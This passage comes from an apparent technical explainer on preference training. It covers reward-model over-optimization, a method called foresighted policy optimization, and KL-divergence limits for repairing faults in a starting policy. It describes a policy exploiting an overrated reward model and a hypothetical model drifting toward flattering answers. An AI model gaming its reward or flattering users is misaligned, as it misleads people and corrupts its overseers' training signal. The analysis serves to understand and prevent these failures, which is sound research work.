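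Their analysis compares standard training with an ideal version that accounts for the next reward model. That version maximizes the current reward plus a steering term, which estimates how a response would change future rewards if it entered the training data. If the reward model overrates a response, retraining it on that response should lower the score, so the steering term is negative. Standard methods omit this term and treat the current reward model as fixed.

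Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of the missing term, a method they call foresighted policy optimization (FPO). For a reward model trained with squared error, the approximate correction for response y is

−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

where U is the true utility and ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to the reward model's weights. The correction is largest where the reward is too high and retraining can easily change it. Developers don't know U, so a practical version uses the change in a response's score between the last two reward models. If the score fell from 8 to 7, the response gets a penalty proportional to 1.

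In a simulation with ten-dimensional actions, standard training moved towards the best action, then drifted away as it exploited the reward model. FPO reached the best action, but it had access to the true utility. The reward model was a small network trained on a buffer of only 50 recent examples. This collapse was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true utility, and a larger network could make standard training work much better.

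The language model experiment used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 iterations, the model generated eight responses and trained on the one with the highest score. A separate frozen Llama model supplied the preferences. The researchers retrained only the final layer of the reward model, which limited what it could learn. They compared the trained models on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Qwen3.5-9B was the judge.

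| Comparison | FPO wins | Standard wins | Ties | FPO win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the judge's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Practical FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

In the table's first row, "the judge" is the frozen Llama model that labelled the training data. That version of FPO used the judge when choosing among the eight responses, and standard training did not, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The practical version of FPO didn't use the judge, and its advantage was small (p = 0.03 in a one-sided test). These comparisons are between training methods, so they don't show that standard training made the model worse than π0. The case for collapse therefore rests mainly on the theory and the small simulations. Wolf and colleagues' experiments are evidence against collapse, since retraining reduced over-optimization in most of their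 settings.

Neither of the main FPO experiments capped total divergence. The steering term is the same whether the anchor is fixed or refreshed, so refreshing the anchor doesn't cause the problem or remove it. But a total limit could weaken the loop by keeping the new comparisons varied.

Suppose π0 gives flattering answers 20% of the time and the reward model overrates them. A limit of 0.3 nats keeps flattery below about 55%. At that rate, if the model writes both responses in each pair, about half the pairs contain one flattering and one non-flattering answer, so a good judge can still teach the reward model that flattery is worse. At 95% flattery, only about one pair in ten would contain both kinds. A limit above 1.61 nats would allow the model to flatter every time, and then no pair would include a non-flattering answer for the judge to prefer.

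Rejecting a round also helps, because the rejected model doesn't write responses for the next set of comparisons. Accepted models still do, however, and a reward model can get worse even while the total divergence stays constant. A team that suspects this loop should keep older comparisons, include responses from π0 and use a reward model large enough to learn from both.

### Repairing faults in π0

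Preference training is often meant to change π0's behaviour, but it takes a lot of divergence to correct a fault that π0 usually shows or to teach it to solve a problem that it usually fails. For a fault, the minimum divergence for one prompt is again ln(1/p), where p is now the share of π0's responses without the fault.

| How often π0 shows the fault | Minimum KL to remove it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
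| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.30 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |

With a limit of 5 nats on the prompt in the last row, even the best possible training would leave the fault in about 20% of responses. Small faults can also add up in long tasks. If an agent makes an avoidable mistake in 5% of its actions, independently at each step, removing all of these mistakes from a 100-step task takes about 5.1 nats.

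How much of a team's divergence budget a repair uses depends on which prompts the team averages over. If π0 has a fault on 1% of prompts and shows it 99.9% of the time on those prompts, a full repair adds about 7 nats on them but only 0.07 nats to the average over all prompts. A separate limit of 5 nats for the faulty prompts would therefore block the full repair.

Laidlaw and colleagues' results suggest how much a poor starting policy can matter. The best penalized agents achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 21% in the pandemic simulation. Errors in the proxy reward explain some of that shortfall, so not all of it is improvement lost by staying near the starting policy. Cohen and colleagues accept that their own proposal has a similar limit, because an agent that stays close to human behaviour may be unable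 to use abilities that people lack.

Faults in π0 also weaken the guarantees about harmful outputs, because these guarantees are all relative to π0. If π0 already causes a harm in 5% of responses, a cap that lets no response become more than 148 times as likely would still allow that harm in every response.

The simplest remedy is to repair known faults with better demonstrations before the first preference round, and to test the repaired model before adopting it as π0. The repair then uses none of the budget. If a team finds a fault later, it can set a larger limit for the affected prompts and require direct tests of the model's behaviour on them. The team can't confirm the repair from KL alone, because removing a refusal can take just as much divergence as adding one.
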